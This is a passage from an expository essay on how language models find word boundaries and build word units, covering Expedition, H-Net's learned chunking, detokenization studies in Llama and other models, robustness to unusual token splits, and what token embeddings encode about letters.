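| 1 | ma / n / a / ge / me / nt / o / ft / he / se |
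| 2 | ma / na / ge / ment / oft / hese |
| 3 | mana / gement / ofthese |

In layer 1 the program joined the "f" of "of" to the "t" of "these". The higher layers can join units but not split them, so the mistake remained in "ofthese".

### The score that rewards larger units

The program needs a reason to prefer "the" to three separate letters. Ordinary measures of prediction discourage long units, because a whole word is harder to predict than its next letter. Madani (2023), in *An information theoretic score for learning hierarchical concepts*, uses a score that compares the program with a crude predictor that knows only how common each character is. For a unit $C$ made up of the characters $c_1$ to $c_k$, it is

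$$\mathrm{CORE}(C) = \log \frac{\mathrm{pred}(C)}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{prior}(c_i)}$$

Here $\mathrm{pred}(C)$ is the probability of $C$ predicted from the neighbouring units, and $\mathrm{prior}(c_i)$ is the overall frequency of a character. The score of a whole segmentation is the average of its units' scores. The program has no data on how well neighbours predict a new unit, so it treats $\mathrm{pred}(C)$ as 1 for the unit's first 50 uses. Otherwise it might never use new units.

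An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the average favours joining. Suppose two characters each make up a tenth of the text, and their neighbours predict each of them with probability 0.3. Each scores log(0.3/0.1), so the average is about 1.1. If the two are joined into a pair that makes up a hundredth of the text, and the neighbours predict the pair with probability 0.3 times 0.3, or 0.09, the prediction is no better than before. But the score rises to log(0.09/0.01), or about 2.2. The pair would need a probability of only 0.03 to match the original average.

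Suppose two characters receive probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$ separately and have overall frequencies $q_1$ and $q_2$. Joining them raises the average whenever the pair's probability exceeds $\sqrt{P_1 P_2 q_1 q_2}$. This threshold is lower than $P_1P_2$ whenever context helps to predict the characters. The score can therefore rise even when the joined characters have no particular connection, and only the statistical test in the joining step guards against such joins.

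### How well it finds words

Expedition's input has no spaces, yet its most frequent new units in the third layer include "research", "project" and "develop". But the most frequent is "sand", which the program used 54,456 times, although the word "sand" occurs only hundreds of times in the text. Nearly all the other uses seem to come from phrases like "projects and", where a plural "s" comes before "and".

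Here is how two of Madani's models segmented "regarding the conservation and management of these magnificent":

- Three layers: reg / arding / the / conser / vation / and / mana / gement / ofthese / magni / fice / nt
- Four layers: regardingthe / conserv / ationa / ndman / a / gementofthe / s / emagni / fic / ent

The three-layer model made 11 cuts, 5 of them inside words, and isolated "the" and "and" exactly. The four-layer model made 9 cuts, 8 of them inside words, and isolated no word exactly. Yet the four-layer model's segmentation has the higher score, 17.3 against 11.7.

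This line is unusually bad for the larger model. With the same amount of search, the average number of cuts inside words fell from 23.1 per line with one layer to 9.8 with three and 7.3 with four. These counts exaggerate the improvement, because models with longer units make fewer cuts of every kind. The share of cuts that fall inside words is a better measure, and it was 73.5% for a model with two layers and a narrow search and 67.2% for the model with three layers and a wide one. A typical line has a little over 50 places to cut and about eight real word boundaries, so random cuts would be wrong about 85% of the time. Expedition does find real structure, though most of its cuts still fall inside words.

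Madani also trained a smaller version of Expedition and two standard methods on about 21,000 lines and compared their log-loss, which is lower when a method gives the right letter a higher probability. In predicting the first letter of a word, Expedition scored 3.43, a small transformer 3.22, and a program that stores frequent strings 3.47. For the last letter, Expedition scored 2.1, the transformer 0.76, and the string-storing program 0.68. One reason is that Expedition doesn't make good use of a unit until it has seen the whole string. Its unit for "project" doesn't help it complete "projec", which most people can finish easily.

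### Whether these strings are concepts

Madani writes that he calls the units concepts rather than "features" because each has parts, belongs to larger units, predicts its neighbours and is predicted by them. The distinction is fair, since the entries in a tokenizer's vocabulary have no such connections. Still, the units do better on some of the five tests for concepts than on others.

Expedition's units easily pass the test of causal role, because the program's predictions come directly from the units and their weights. The units also combine, but only by being placed next to each other. "Conser" and "vation" can form "conservation", but the program cannot combine "conservation" with a property, such as being a long word or starting with "c".

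The units fail most clearly at unification. Each unit matches one exact string, so the program treats "the", "The" and a misspelled "teh" as unrelated. Madani acknowledges that Expedition learns only concatenations and can't yet form a group such as the ten digits. He describes a way to let the unit for "apple" match "abple", but the program doesn't include it. The layers add to the problem because the program stores several copies of the same string, each with separate predictions. Someone with the concept LETTER A knows that the article "a" and the "a" in "cat" are the same letter, whereas Expedition separates them by design and links them only as copies.

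It is also hard to say whether a unit such as "sand" represents the string s-a-n-d or the English word, though the string is more plausible. If it represents the string, Expedition's use of it in "projectsand" is correct because those four letters are there, and since the program accepts only exact matches, the unit could never be wrong. If it represents the word, it is wrong nearly every time, but the program never treats those uses as mistakes about a word. The program can learn that "sand" is a poor way to segment some lines, which is a more limited kind of correction.

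So Madani's term is a reasonable technical label for a stored string with connections, but it leaves out the ability to treat different things as the same, which is part of what psychologists mean by a concept. An exemplar theorist might regard the strings as stored examples, but would still want the program to compare new strings with them by similarity.

### Networks that track boundaries

Neural networks can also find words without a word list, and researchers noticed this well before the current interest in models without tokenizers. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018) and Hahn and Baroni (2019) examined recurrent networks trained to predict the next character. These networks read one character at a time and updated a single hidden state. Hahn and Baroni had removed the spaces from their training text. The networks contained units that responded at word boundaries, but these units also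 responded at the edges of morphemes and multiword expressions.

Those responses make more sense if the network was tracking how strongly neighbouring characters belong together, though they would be errors in a word detector. The "ing" in "walking" is a unit of a sort, and so is "New York", so predicting characters doesn't require a network to treat words differently from other units. These networks are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that a model can represent boundaries that nobody marked for it.

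### How H-Net decides where to cut

The recurrent networks still processed every character separately, whatever boundaries they had found. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduced H-Net, which has no tokenizer and uses the boundaries it finds to shorten the text. A small encoder network reads the bytes and produces a vector for each. H-Net then groups the bytes into chunks and passes one vector per chunk to a much larger main network. Another small network, the decoder, turns the results into predictions about single bytes.

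To decide whether to start a new chunk at byte $t$, H-Net computes a query $q_t$ from the vector at that byte and a key $k_{t-1}$ from the vector before it. The boundary score is

$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{q_t \cdot k_{t-1}}{\|q_t\|\,\|k_{t-1}\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. A similarity of 0.8 gives a boundary score of 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so H-Net continues the same chunk. A similarity of −0.2 gives a score of 0.6, so H-Net starts a new chunk. The formula builds in the assumption that neighbouring vectors are less similar where the context changes. But training determines how H-Net computes $q$ and $k$, so it also determines which vectors come out as similar.

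A decision to cut or not to cut is hard to train, because a network learns by making small adjustments and there is no such thing as a slightly different yes or no. Hwang and colleagues get around this by blending. When H-Net is sure of a boundary, it uses the new chunk's vector as it is. When the score is close to 0.5, it mixes in about as much of what came before:

$$\bar z_t = P_t \hat z_t + (1-P_t)\,\bar z_{t-1}$$

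Here $\hat z_t$ is the main network's output for a chunk, $P_t$ is the boundary score at that chunk, and $\bar z_t$ is the blended result. With blending, a small change in the boundary score makes a small change in the predictions, so training can move the boundaries. In the example "new product!", the ideal cuts separate "pro" from "duct", and blending reduces the effect of an uncertain, misplaced cut on the predictions.

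Hwang and colleagues add a penalty that pushes H-Net's average chunk towards a chosen length. Without it, H-Net might cut at nearly every byte, which would save no computation, or cut so rarely that it lost important information. The developers therefore influence how often H-Net cuts, although it learns where to cut.

### What H-Net's chunks are like

Hwang and colleagues set a target of six bytes per chunk for a version of H-Net with a single stage of chunking. At the smaller of two model sizes, it averaged 4.8 bytes, close to the 4.6 bytes per token of GPT-2's tokenizer. Cutting English at spaces and similar characters gives about 6.0 bytes per chunk. This version therefore makes more cuts than there are spaces, and at least a fifth of them must fall elsewhere. A version with two stages, which groups the first chunks into larger ones, ended up averaging 7.0 bytes. It makes fewer cuts than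 there are spaces, so some of its chunks must cross word boundaries.

From looking at examples, Hwang and colleagues judge that the boundaries pick out meaningful units. That is weak evidence by itself, since people are good at seeing sense in a list of fragments. Scoring the cuts against a linguist's list is more informative. A 2025 variant called H-Net++ found morpheme boundaries in Persian with an F1 score of 73.8%. F1 combines the share of the model's cuts that are correct, $P$, with the share of true boundaries that it finds, $R$:

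$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the two shares were equal, about one cut in four would be wrong and the model would miss about one true boundary in four. This is a good result for a model that had to learn where to cut, although many of its boundaries still differ from those linguists mark.

There is better evidence that the position of the cuts affects how well the model performs. Hwang and colleagues trained versions that cut the text differently, using the same text and a similar amount of computation for each. A version that cut every six bytes did much worse than the others. One that cut at spaces matched a standard transformer with GPT-2's tokenizer, and the version with learned cuts did better still. The advantage was larger in Chinese, which has no spaces. On a Chinese test of identifying what pronouns refer to, H-Net scored 66.3 and the tokenized transformer 59.9. The models had roughly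 a billion parameters and were trained on about 100 billion tokens' worth of text, so the comparison is weak evidence about much larger ones.

### A boundary is not yet a category

Suppose H-Net cuts both "walking" and "talking" just before "ing". It has found the same boundary twice, but it may or may not treat what follows as the same unit. A boundary separates a stretch of text from its surroundings, but H-Net has a category only if it treats that stretch like others elsewhere. Similarly, someone listening to a foreign language might learn to hear where the words end without being able to tell whether a word has come up before.

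A learner can also have the category without finding the boundaries between words. Grainger and colleagues showed their baboons one string at a time, so the baboons didn't have to find where each string began and ended. They learned to sort the strings into two groups, perhaps without learning a unit for any particular word. The infants heard an unbroken stream, but we can't tell from their listening times whether they had a unit for "golatu" or only a sense of where the stream became less predictable.

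In Expedition, a fixed rule allows two stretches of text in the same layer to activate the same unit only if they have the same characters. This makes the system's categories easy to inspect but very narrow. In an ordinary language model, two occurrences of the token "est" likewise share an embedding.

H-Net has no list of chunks and no fixed embedding for "ing". It computes each chunk's vector from its bytes and the preceding context, so the vector for "ing" after "walk" will differ from the one after "talk". This could be an advantage, because H-Net can treat the "ing" in "king" differently, or give "Walking" and "walking" nearly the same vector, which Expedition can't do. But the boundary formula guarantees neither, and the F1 score for Persian doesn't measure whether the model represents a suffix as the same unit when it appears in different words.

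Researchers could check this by training a probe to recognise the verb ending "ing" after some stems, such as "walk" and "sing", and testing it on new stems and on "king" and "morning", which it should reject. If the probe passed, they could then replace the vector for "ing" in one sentence with the vector for "ed" from another and see whether H-Net continues as if the verb were in the past tense. If it does so for many verbs, it has a category for the ending as well as a tendency to place a boundary before it.

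## How subword pieces are joined into words

Most language models, unlike H-Net, receive text that a tokenizer has already split into pieces, and the pieces may have no connection to the word's meaning. Llama 2's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The model can still process the word, so it must combine the pieces, which researchers call detokenization. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the last piece is the first place where the model can have information about the whole word, and researchers look for the combined representation there. If they find the same representation of "northeastern" however the tokenizer splits the word, it is a better candidate for a concept than any of the pieces.

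### Signs that models join the pieces

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, trace the idea of detokenization, or joining subword pieces into words, to 2022 work that found early-layer neurons that responded to "Libertarian" when the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) suggests that models don't have a separate neuron for each word. It searched Pythia, a family of open models, for neurons that respond to compounds such as "social security" but not to either word when paired with a different one. It found many, but on a wider range of text each of them also fired on many unrelated sequences. One responded both to "prime factors" and to the fragment "International Coven". Adding up the activations of three such neurons picked out "social security" almost perfectly, so the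 model seems to represent the phrase as a pattern across neurons that it also uses for other things.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied whole hidden states, mainly in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits and shuffled the pieces to make nonwords, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier using the hidden state at the last piece distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy in the best layer. At the second-to-last piece of longer words, accuracy was only 61%. The model therefore represents that a word is complete, and not only that its pieces often occur together.

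Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the hidden state also identifies the word by splitting words that are normally one token, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". They compared the hidden state at "ts" with every embedding in the vocabulary. Around layer 15, the original word's embedding was the closest more than 80% of the time.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state of the word's last piece and put it in place of the word in a new prompt that asked the model to repeat that word. States from layers 5 to 7 worked best, and the model wrote out the right word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", their name for a store of words that goes beyond the tokenizer's list.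 The method may also have failed to read some words that the model does represent.

The joined states can replace the pieces. Kaplan and colleagues converted them into new vocabulary entries and briefly trained an adjustment to those entries, without changing the rest of the model. On Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original model and 47.3% for a version that gave each new word the average of its pieces' embeddings.

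### Token erasure

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the token at each position and the tokens just before it. At the last piece of a split word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers. It did not fall like this at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues infer that the model overwrites the pieces as it forms a representation of the whole.

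Llama 2 receives the word "patrolling" as "pat" and "rolling". Neither piece contributes to the word's meaning, so Feucht and colleagues argue that the model must have stored what the combination means. However, if a linear probe stops working, that doesn't prove the information is gone, since the model may have moved it into a form the probe can't read.

Erasure is a useful clue that pieces have been joined, but it is a poor way to list the words a model stores. Feucht and colleagues also tried to make such a list by looking for sequences with strong erasure. In 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences from Llama 2, of which 44.9% were split words or names, but they found fewer than 2% of the split words in those articles. For Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, and many of the rest were longer phrases such as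 "gold medalists".

### A score for successful joining

None of this work isolates the part of the model that joins the pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, did so with activation patching. They also worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, and used 8,933 English words that its tokenizer keeps whole. Splitting these words artificially gave them a standard of comparison, namely what the model computes when it reads the same word intact. Their score, which they call canonicity, is

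$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\big(h_{\text{split}},\, h_{\text{whole}}\big)$$

Here $h_{\text{split}}$ is the hidden state at the last piece of the split word and $h_{\text{whole}}$ is the hidden state at the intact word, both from the second-to-last layer. A score near 1 means the two hidden states are almost the same.

The model's top prediction for the next token was more likely to be the same as for the intact word when the split had a high score. It was the same for 78% of splits in the highest-scoring fifth and 24% in the lowest-scoring fifth.

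Whether a model joins subword pieces into a word can depend on where the word is split. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. When it is split into "advance" and "d", which leaves a real word intact, the model instead predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Similarly, Llama 2 recovers "shown" from "sh" and "own" (0.96) but not from "show" and "n" (0.29).

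A likely reason is that "vanced" hardly ever occurs outside "advanced", so it almost identifies the word by itself, while "d" could belong to thousands of words. If so, a high score might reflect how distinctive the last piece is more than any joining of the pieces. Busigin and Pinter's experiments avoid this problem by comparing words that share a piece.

### What attention does and what the feed-forward step does

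Llama 2 recovers "poor" well from "po" and "or" (0.91) but "error" badly from "err" and "or" (0.48). Both splits end in the same piece, so the difference must come from the first piece, and only attention can carry information between positions. Busigin and Pinter assembled 6,409 pairs like this. For each pair, they ran the model on the failed split and replaced one attention layer's output at the last piece with the output recorded from the successful split. Then they checked whether the final state moved towards the successful word, here from "error" towards "poor".

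Replacing the attention output in layer 1 had the largest effect. (They count from zero, so this is the model's second layer.) On average, the state's similarity to the successful word rose from 0.44 to 0.69, and the successful split itself scored 0.91. The patch therefore closed

$$\frac{0.69 - 0.44}{0.91 - 0.44} \approx 53\%$$

of the gap. A patch from an unrelated word closed only 8%. The model's predictions moved too. Its top prediction matched that for the intact successful word 27.6% of the time after the patch, compared with 3.5% before.

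Attention also carries information between separate words, so the effect might have been unrelated to joining subword pieces. To check, Busigin and Pinter patched between pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that applies to both cases, patching closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs, compared with 50.8% for split words.

Other pairs share the first piece. The model recovers "folder" from "fo" and "lder" (0.94) but does poorly with "fo" and "od" (0.51). Attention brings nearly the same information from "fo" in both cases. Swapping attention's layer 1 output closed 1% of the gap, while swapping the output of the feed-forward step in the same layer closed 53%.

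So attention passes along information about the first piece, and the feed-forward step combines it with the last piece. Three heads carry most of this information, but their output is still far from a finished word, with a cosine of only about 0.05 to the embedding of the intact word. Layer 1 does only part of the joining. Each patch leaves nearly half the gap open, and in the pairs with the same last piece, the feed-forward step in layer 2 had a larger effect than the one in layer 1.

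Models need more layers to join words with more pieces. When the piece that differs between two words comes first, by layer 2 the hidden state at the last piece contains most of the information the model needs for two-piece words, and by layer 6 it does for six-piece words. The middle pieces also relay information. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted the hidden states of all the middle pieces, the score fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words.

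Busigin and Pinter could study only words that are normally a single token, because other words have no single-token version to compare with. Models need detokenization most for rare words and names, which tokenizers routinely split, and the mechanism might differ for them. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model could represent the split word adequately, but in a different direction from the single token.

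### Why some models take longer

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, which came from eight families and had between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. The number of layers needed varied with how the model represents position. Older models learn a separate list of numbers for each position and add it to the embedding. Rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so their dot product reflects the distance between two tokens. A third method, ALiBi, lowers the attention score in proportion to that distance.

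The table gives the first layer at which copying the hidden state at the last piece closes at least 80% of the gap.

| Positional encoding | Models | Words in two pieces | Words in four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, Llama 2, Gemma 2, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | 5 | 17 |
| Learned positions | GPT-Neo, two GPT-2 models, two OPT models | 5–10 | 11–17 |

GPT-J and GPT-Neo make a good comparison because they share a tokenizer and a training corpus. GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reaches the threshold at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned position embeddings, reaches it at layer 5. They also differ in size, but size doesn't separate the two groups across the twelve models. Busigin and Pinter suspect that when attention scores reflect distance directly, a head can pick out the previous token in a single step. They haven't tested this, and the models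 differ in more than positional encoding.

Models with learned positions do start early. Kamoda and colleagues showed this for GPT-2 from its weights alone, without running the model on any text. Leaving out scaling and bias terms, the score that decides how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ in the first layer is

$$(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^\top = e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top$$

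where $e$ is a token's embedding, $p$ is the list of numbers for its position and $W$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. The first term on the right depends only on which two tokens they are. For the piece "iens", the token with the highest value in two of the heads is "sap", which makes "sapiens". For "tarian" it is "Liber". The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. Together they direct attention to pieces that are both close and likely to belong to the same word. The first attention layer thus already contains some knowledge of which pieces go together, even though GPT-2 needs several more layers to finish the job.

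### Looking words up or composing them

Kaplan and colleagues think models retrieve the joined word from memory in their feed-forward layers. To test this, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward outputs that most resembled the intact word. These outputs occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of outputs at random made little difference. The test is slightly circular, because they removed outputs for resembling the word and then checked whether the hidden state still resembled it.

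In a second test, which avoids the circularity, Kaplan and colleagues asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. It got 88% right with nothing removed, 74% after they removed outputs at random, and 41% after they removed the outputs that resembled the country's name.

Busigin and Pinter argue against retrieval. They multiplied the output of the feed-forward step in layer 1 by factors from 0 to 4. The score rose from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at 1, the normal strength, and then declined, with no sudden jumps. They conclude that this rules out a discrete lookup, where an entry either matches or doesn't, and shows that the layer composes words continuously.

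The result seems weaker than that. They scaled the output after the layer had computed it, so the score could change just as smoothly if the layer had looked the word up as a stored vector. A more telling experiment would be to change the layer's input gradually from the signal for "po" to the signal for "err" and check whether the output switches suddenly from "poor" to "error".

The lookup and composition accounts are also closer than their names suggest. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that the model combines several vectors to form a word and may retrieve it in more than one layer.

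Models may also differ from each other. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested the simplest kind of composition, which is adding the vectors of two pieces. They put the sums for a set of training words in a matrix $X$ and the vectors of the intact words in a matrix $Y$, and found the rotation (possibly with a reflection) $W$ that minimises

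$$\|WX - Y\|$$

Then they applied $W$ to the sums for new words and checked whether the nearest intact word was the right one. This worked well in Aya Expanse and Gemma 2 through nearly all layers, and less well in Falcon and Qwen 2.5. In Llama 3 and 3.1 it worked only moderately, and only with the starting embeddings. But when Llama processed the two pieces together instead of separately, their sum matched the intact word well in its middle layers. Peng and colleagues think this may mean Llama relies more on memorised combinations.

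In every model, addition worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared" and "hotpot", than for words like "limit", which was split into "li" and "mit". One would expect this if models compose words when the parts help and memorise the rest. But the comparison is rough, because the splits did not always follow the meaningful parts.

If models look words up, then "northeastern" is a stored category in a fairly literal sense, because something in the weights is specific to that word and different inputs can retrieve it. If models compose words, there may be no separate stored item, and the category exists only in the sense that different inputs lead to nearly the same hidden state. An atomist could accept either account, but a stored item would be easier to remove, which would make the causal test cleaner. Composition also requires some storage, because the meaning of "patrolling"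 can't be worked out from "pat" and "rolling". The evidence best fits models that store such knowledge but spread it over heads and neurons that many words share.

### One word from different splits

A joined representation does well on the unification test if different inputs lead to it, and unusual splits of the same word are the easiest case. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three chatbot models English prompts split at random into smaller tokens than usual. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. With every character as a separate token, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

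These percentages somewhat overstate the models' performance, because many of the tests are multiple choice. On one set of science questions, most with four options, OLMo 2 fell from 77.0% to 39.6%, where guessing would give about 25%. Still, Qwen's results are impressive for a model that had hardly seen such splits in training. They are also consistent with the failures Busigin and Pinter reported, because a full question supplies context that can make up for a badly joined word.

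Zheng and colleagues also tested single words. When they asked Llama 3.1 to repeat an oddly split word and correct any typos, it gave the right word 92.0% of the time. But when they showed it an oddly split word next to a real misspelling of the same word and asked which was misspelled, it was right only 55.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is a serious weakness in a form concept, because someone who has a concept of the written word "cat" knows that c-a-t is the correct spelling, however the letters are grouped. It hardly matters for a meaning concept, since a misspelled "cat" still refers to cats.

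Models also join pieces into words less reliably in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages. Random splits hurt Llama 3.1 8B the most, lowering its scores by 23.7% on average, while Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9% and Qwen3 8B lost 11.4%. Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Further training on unusual splits of English text made the models more robust in other languages as well. This suggests that part of the skill is general, since the improvement would be hard to explain if the models had only memorised splits word by word.

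### Misspellings and scripts

A misspelling changes a word's letters as well as its tokens. When Kaplan and colleagues deleted, inserted or swapped letters in single-token words, they recovered the correct word from Llama 2's hidden states about 40% of the time in the best layer, and 66% of the time in at least one layer. They recovered correctly spelled words that they had split into several tokens much more often.

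Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, studied misspellings in context. They gave models definitions, such as "a young swan", for which the correct answer was "cygnet". Then they inserted a random character, turning "young" into "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". As a control, they split the correct word into the same number of pieces, such as "y" and "oung". This let them identify neurons that were more active for the misspelling than for the correct word, whether whole or split.

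Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most strongly to misspellings lowered the smallest Gemma 2 model's accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%. Switching off random neurons had no such effect. Accuracy on correct definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do more than repair typos. In all the models tested, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, many such neurons were in the middle layers. Tsuji and colleagues take this as a sign that models use the rest of the sentence to work out the intended word. If so, a model doesn't get from "youneg" to "young" through early detokenization alone.

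The same word in two scripts may share no tokens at all. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Karne ran sentences through five Gemma 3 models and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the last token. For two sets of features $A$ and $B$, the overlap is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

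The same sentence in the two scripts had an average feature overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. If the two feature sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.58 means they share about 73% of their features, and 0.28 means they share about 44%. Changing the script altered the features slightly less than paraphrasing the sentence in the same script, which gave an overlap of 0.54. The overlap between scripts grew with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

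This is good evidence that the features respond to more than particular tokens. But Karne used only 30 sets of sentences, measured whole sentences rather than words, and did not test whether the shared features affect what the model does. Serbian is also a favourable case, because models are trained on plenty of it in both alphabets. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a finding that text in languages with other scripts activates largely different features when written in Latin letters. A model may therefore unify two written forms of a word only if its training text uses both.

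## What models know about the letters inside a token

Many models can spell "lemon" on request even when the word is a single token, so they must have inferred its letters from indirect evidence. LETTER L is a demanding form concept for such a model because it has to cover thousands of tokens whose index numbers have nothing in common.

### Reading letters from an embedding

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained one probe for each letter of the alphabet. The probe for "a", for example, should accept the embedding of "cat" and reject that of "dog". Half the test tokens contained the letter. They kept related forms such as "cat" and "cats" together in either the training set or the test set. They reported an average F1 score of 93.7 for GPT-J, compared with 48.4 for random embeddings.

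The true average is lower than 93.7, because *Linear encoding of character level information in GPT-J* reports scores for single letters ranging from about 83 to 94. Sato and Sasano point out that 93.7 matches the original result for the letter "z" alone.

Token length also inflated the scores. A ten-letter token is more likely to contain an "e" than a three-letter one, and an embedding contains some information about length, since short words tend to be common function words. A probe could do fairly well by predicting that long tokens contain the letter. When Sato and Sasano matched the lengths of tokens with and without each letter, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.0% for GPT-J and from 79.4% to 75.5% for GPT-2. Random guessing would score 50%, so the embeddings still contain a good deal of information about letters.

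Some of what looks like knowledge of letters may be information about grammar. The tokens that Kaushal and Mahowald's "y" probe rated most likely to contain the letter were "lly", "selectively", "subtly" and "mechanically". About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a probe that detected adverbs would often be right about "y". To test how much grammar could explain, they trained probes only on predicted parts of speech and types of name. The best of these scored 61.2, compared with 49.7 for its control, but probes trained on the full embeddings score much higher. The easiest letters to detect also included "q" and "j", which don't mark any common grammatical ending.

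### How a model learns spelling from tokens

Sato and Sasano looked for the source of this information by training nanoGPT on altered text. In one version, they replaced each vocabulary item with its own random string every time it appeared, so that "she dreams she is dreaming" became "wij gkaswd wij dj qwdmfans". This keeps the grammar but destroys any link between a word's spelling and its meaning. In the other, they replaced the letters with new random ones each time a word appeared. They also trained models that took whole words as tokens. The table shows how accurately length-matched probes detected letters in each model's embeddings.

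| Training text | Byte-pair tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| The same random string each time | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| New random letters each time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The surprising figure is 58.2%. Random letters have no pattern to learn, so the information must come from the tokenizer.

The four-word corpus from earlier shows how this can happen. Its first merge joins "e" and "s", and the tokenizer applies that merge before any other, so within a word, a token ending in "e" is never directly followed by one starting with "s". All the tokens ending in "e" share this gap, so a model that learns which tokens follow which may make their embeddings alike in some respect, even though it has never received the letter "e" as part of them. Later merges leave weaker traces of the same kind. In their random text, Sato and Sasano found that a pair of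 letters was more likely to be split between two tokens if its merge came late in the list.

To confirm the explanation, they built a tokenizer with every string of one to three letters in its vocabulary and ran it on random text. Probes then reached 62.4% accuracy. Replacing each token with a random one of the same length, which removes the traces of the merges, lowered accuracy to 50.1%.

The model learned less from random strings that stayed the same than from strings that kept changing, probably because byte-pair encoding turns a recurring string into a single token, which leaves fewer boundaries inside words to learn from.

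English spelling is another source of information about a token's letters. Sato and Sasano tried a tokenizer that cuts words every three letters, so that "enterprise" becomes "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". Probes were right 80.3% of the time for pieces that followed another piece, but only 50.1% of the time for pieces at the start of a word. They attribute the difference to the preceding piece, which limits what can come next. For example, "tch" usually follows a short vowel. But the following piece should also be a clue, so it is strange that the probes did no better than about chance on first pieces.

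When whole words are tokens, words have no internal boundaries, so the 61.2% accuracy must come from links between a word's spelling and its use. "Slip", "slide" and "slope" have related meanings and similar embeddings, so a probe trained to detect the "l" in "slip" and "slide" can guess that "slope" has one too. Sato and Sasano tested this by keeping all tokens with the same letter before the target letter, such as the "sl" words, on the same side of the split between the probe's training and test data. Accuracy fell to 57.3%. It fell to 58.2% when they instead stripped inflections such as "-ed" from the training text, and to 57.3% when they also removed suffixes such as "-ly".

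Kaushal and Mahowald add that the same word can be tokenized in many ways. GPT tokenizers keep "dictionary" whole after a space but otherwise split it into "d" and "ictionary", and they split the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". By a rough estimate, a long word has over 200 tokenizations in a large corpus, counting its variants and misspellings. Information about spelling would let a model connect all of these without memorising each one. In a small experiment with simple word embeddings, splitting 5% of words at random raised the average probe score from 63.2 to 66.0, but splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3.

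These experiments used small models, and Sato and Sasano could not rule out that nanoGPT also learned from word lists or spelling guides in its training text. Larger models probably learn more from such material. A model that learns letters through statistical associations may still end up with a category of letters. Children also learn letters through associations. The important questions are how far the result generalises and what the model can do with it.

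### Spelling a token aloud

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) showed models three spelling examples, such as "hello" followed by "h e l l o", and then had them spell a single token of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its 19,724 test tokens without a mistake, including fragments such as "libert". Amber, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters and a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9% correctly.

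The embeddings alone don't account for Llama's success. Hiraoka and Inui trained a separate probe on the embeddings for each letter position, and for Llama and two similar models, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time. Accuracy dropped steadily from the second letter to the fifth, far below the models' own spelling accuracy. In Llama's hidden states, the later letters suddenly became much easier to identify a little before the middle of the network. In three of the four models, this change occurred at the layer where attention to the token being spelled was strongest.

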